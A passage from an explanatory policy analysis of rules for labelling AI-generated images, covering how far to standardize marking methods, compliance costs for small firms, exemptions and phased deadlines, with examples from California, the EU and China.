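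But leaving the method open can lead to incompatible versions again. In Indicator's March 2026 test, LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed one company's pictures because generators recorded the same information in different ways. China avoids much of this with a compulsory national standard for the labels, but this makes it slower to switch to a better method. A reasonable compromise is to standardize only what the other party must be able to read. For example, a rule could require every mark to be readable with free public software but let each provider choose how to embed it.

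The burden on small firms is harder to remove. A marking system costing $50,000 equals 10% of annual revenue for a company earning $500,000 but 0.1% for one earning $50 million. California's rules apply only above certain user thresholds. The EU's duties also cover small providers, which face lower maximum fines.

How much an exemption reduces safety depends on whether abusers can move to the exempt firms. In mid-2025, TNS (2025) reported that bad actors were increasingly exploiting smaller carriers with older networks. A fraudster needs only one weak carrier, and someone who wants to deceive people with a fake picture can likewise choose a small provider's image generator. An exemption does less harm when the main danger is honest mistakes.

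Phasing in a duty gives small firms time to comply without permanently exempting them, and shared tools can reduce the cost of complying. For example, app developers that use OpenAI's API already receive marked images without building a marking system. A legislature could apply the duty to model providers first and to small apps later, which could then mostly pass on the marks they receive.

Phasing in duties works only if firms believe the deadlines will hold. In the earlier example of two uncertain firms, a provider adopted first only if it thought the deployer had more than a 40% chance of following. A legal deadline can raise that estimate to nearly 100%. But California postponed its generator duties by seven months and the EU gave older generators four more months, so a company may reasonably wonder whether the next deadline will hold. A delay can be justified when a standard isn't ready,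 but it puts firms that prepared on time at a disadvantage and gives others a reason to wait.
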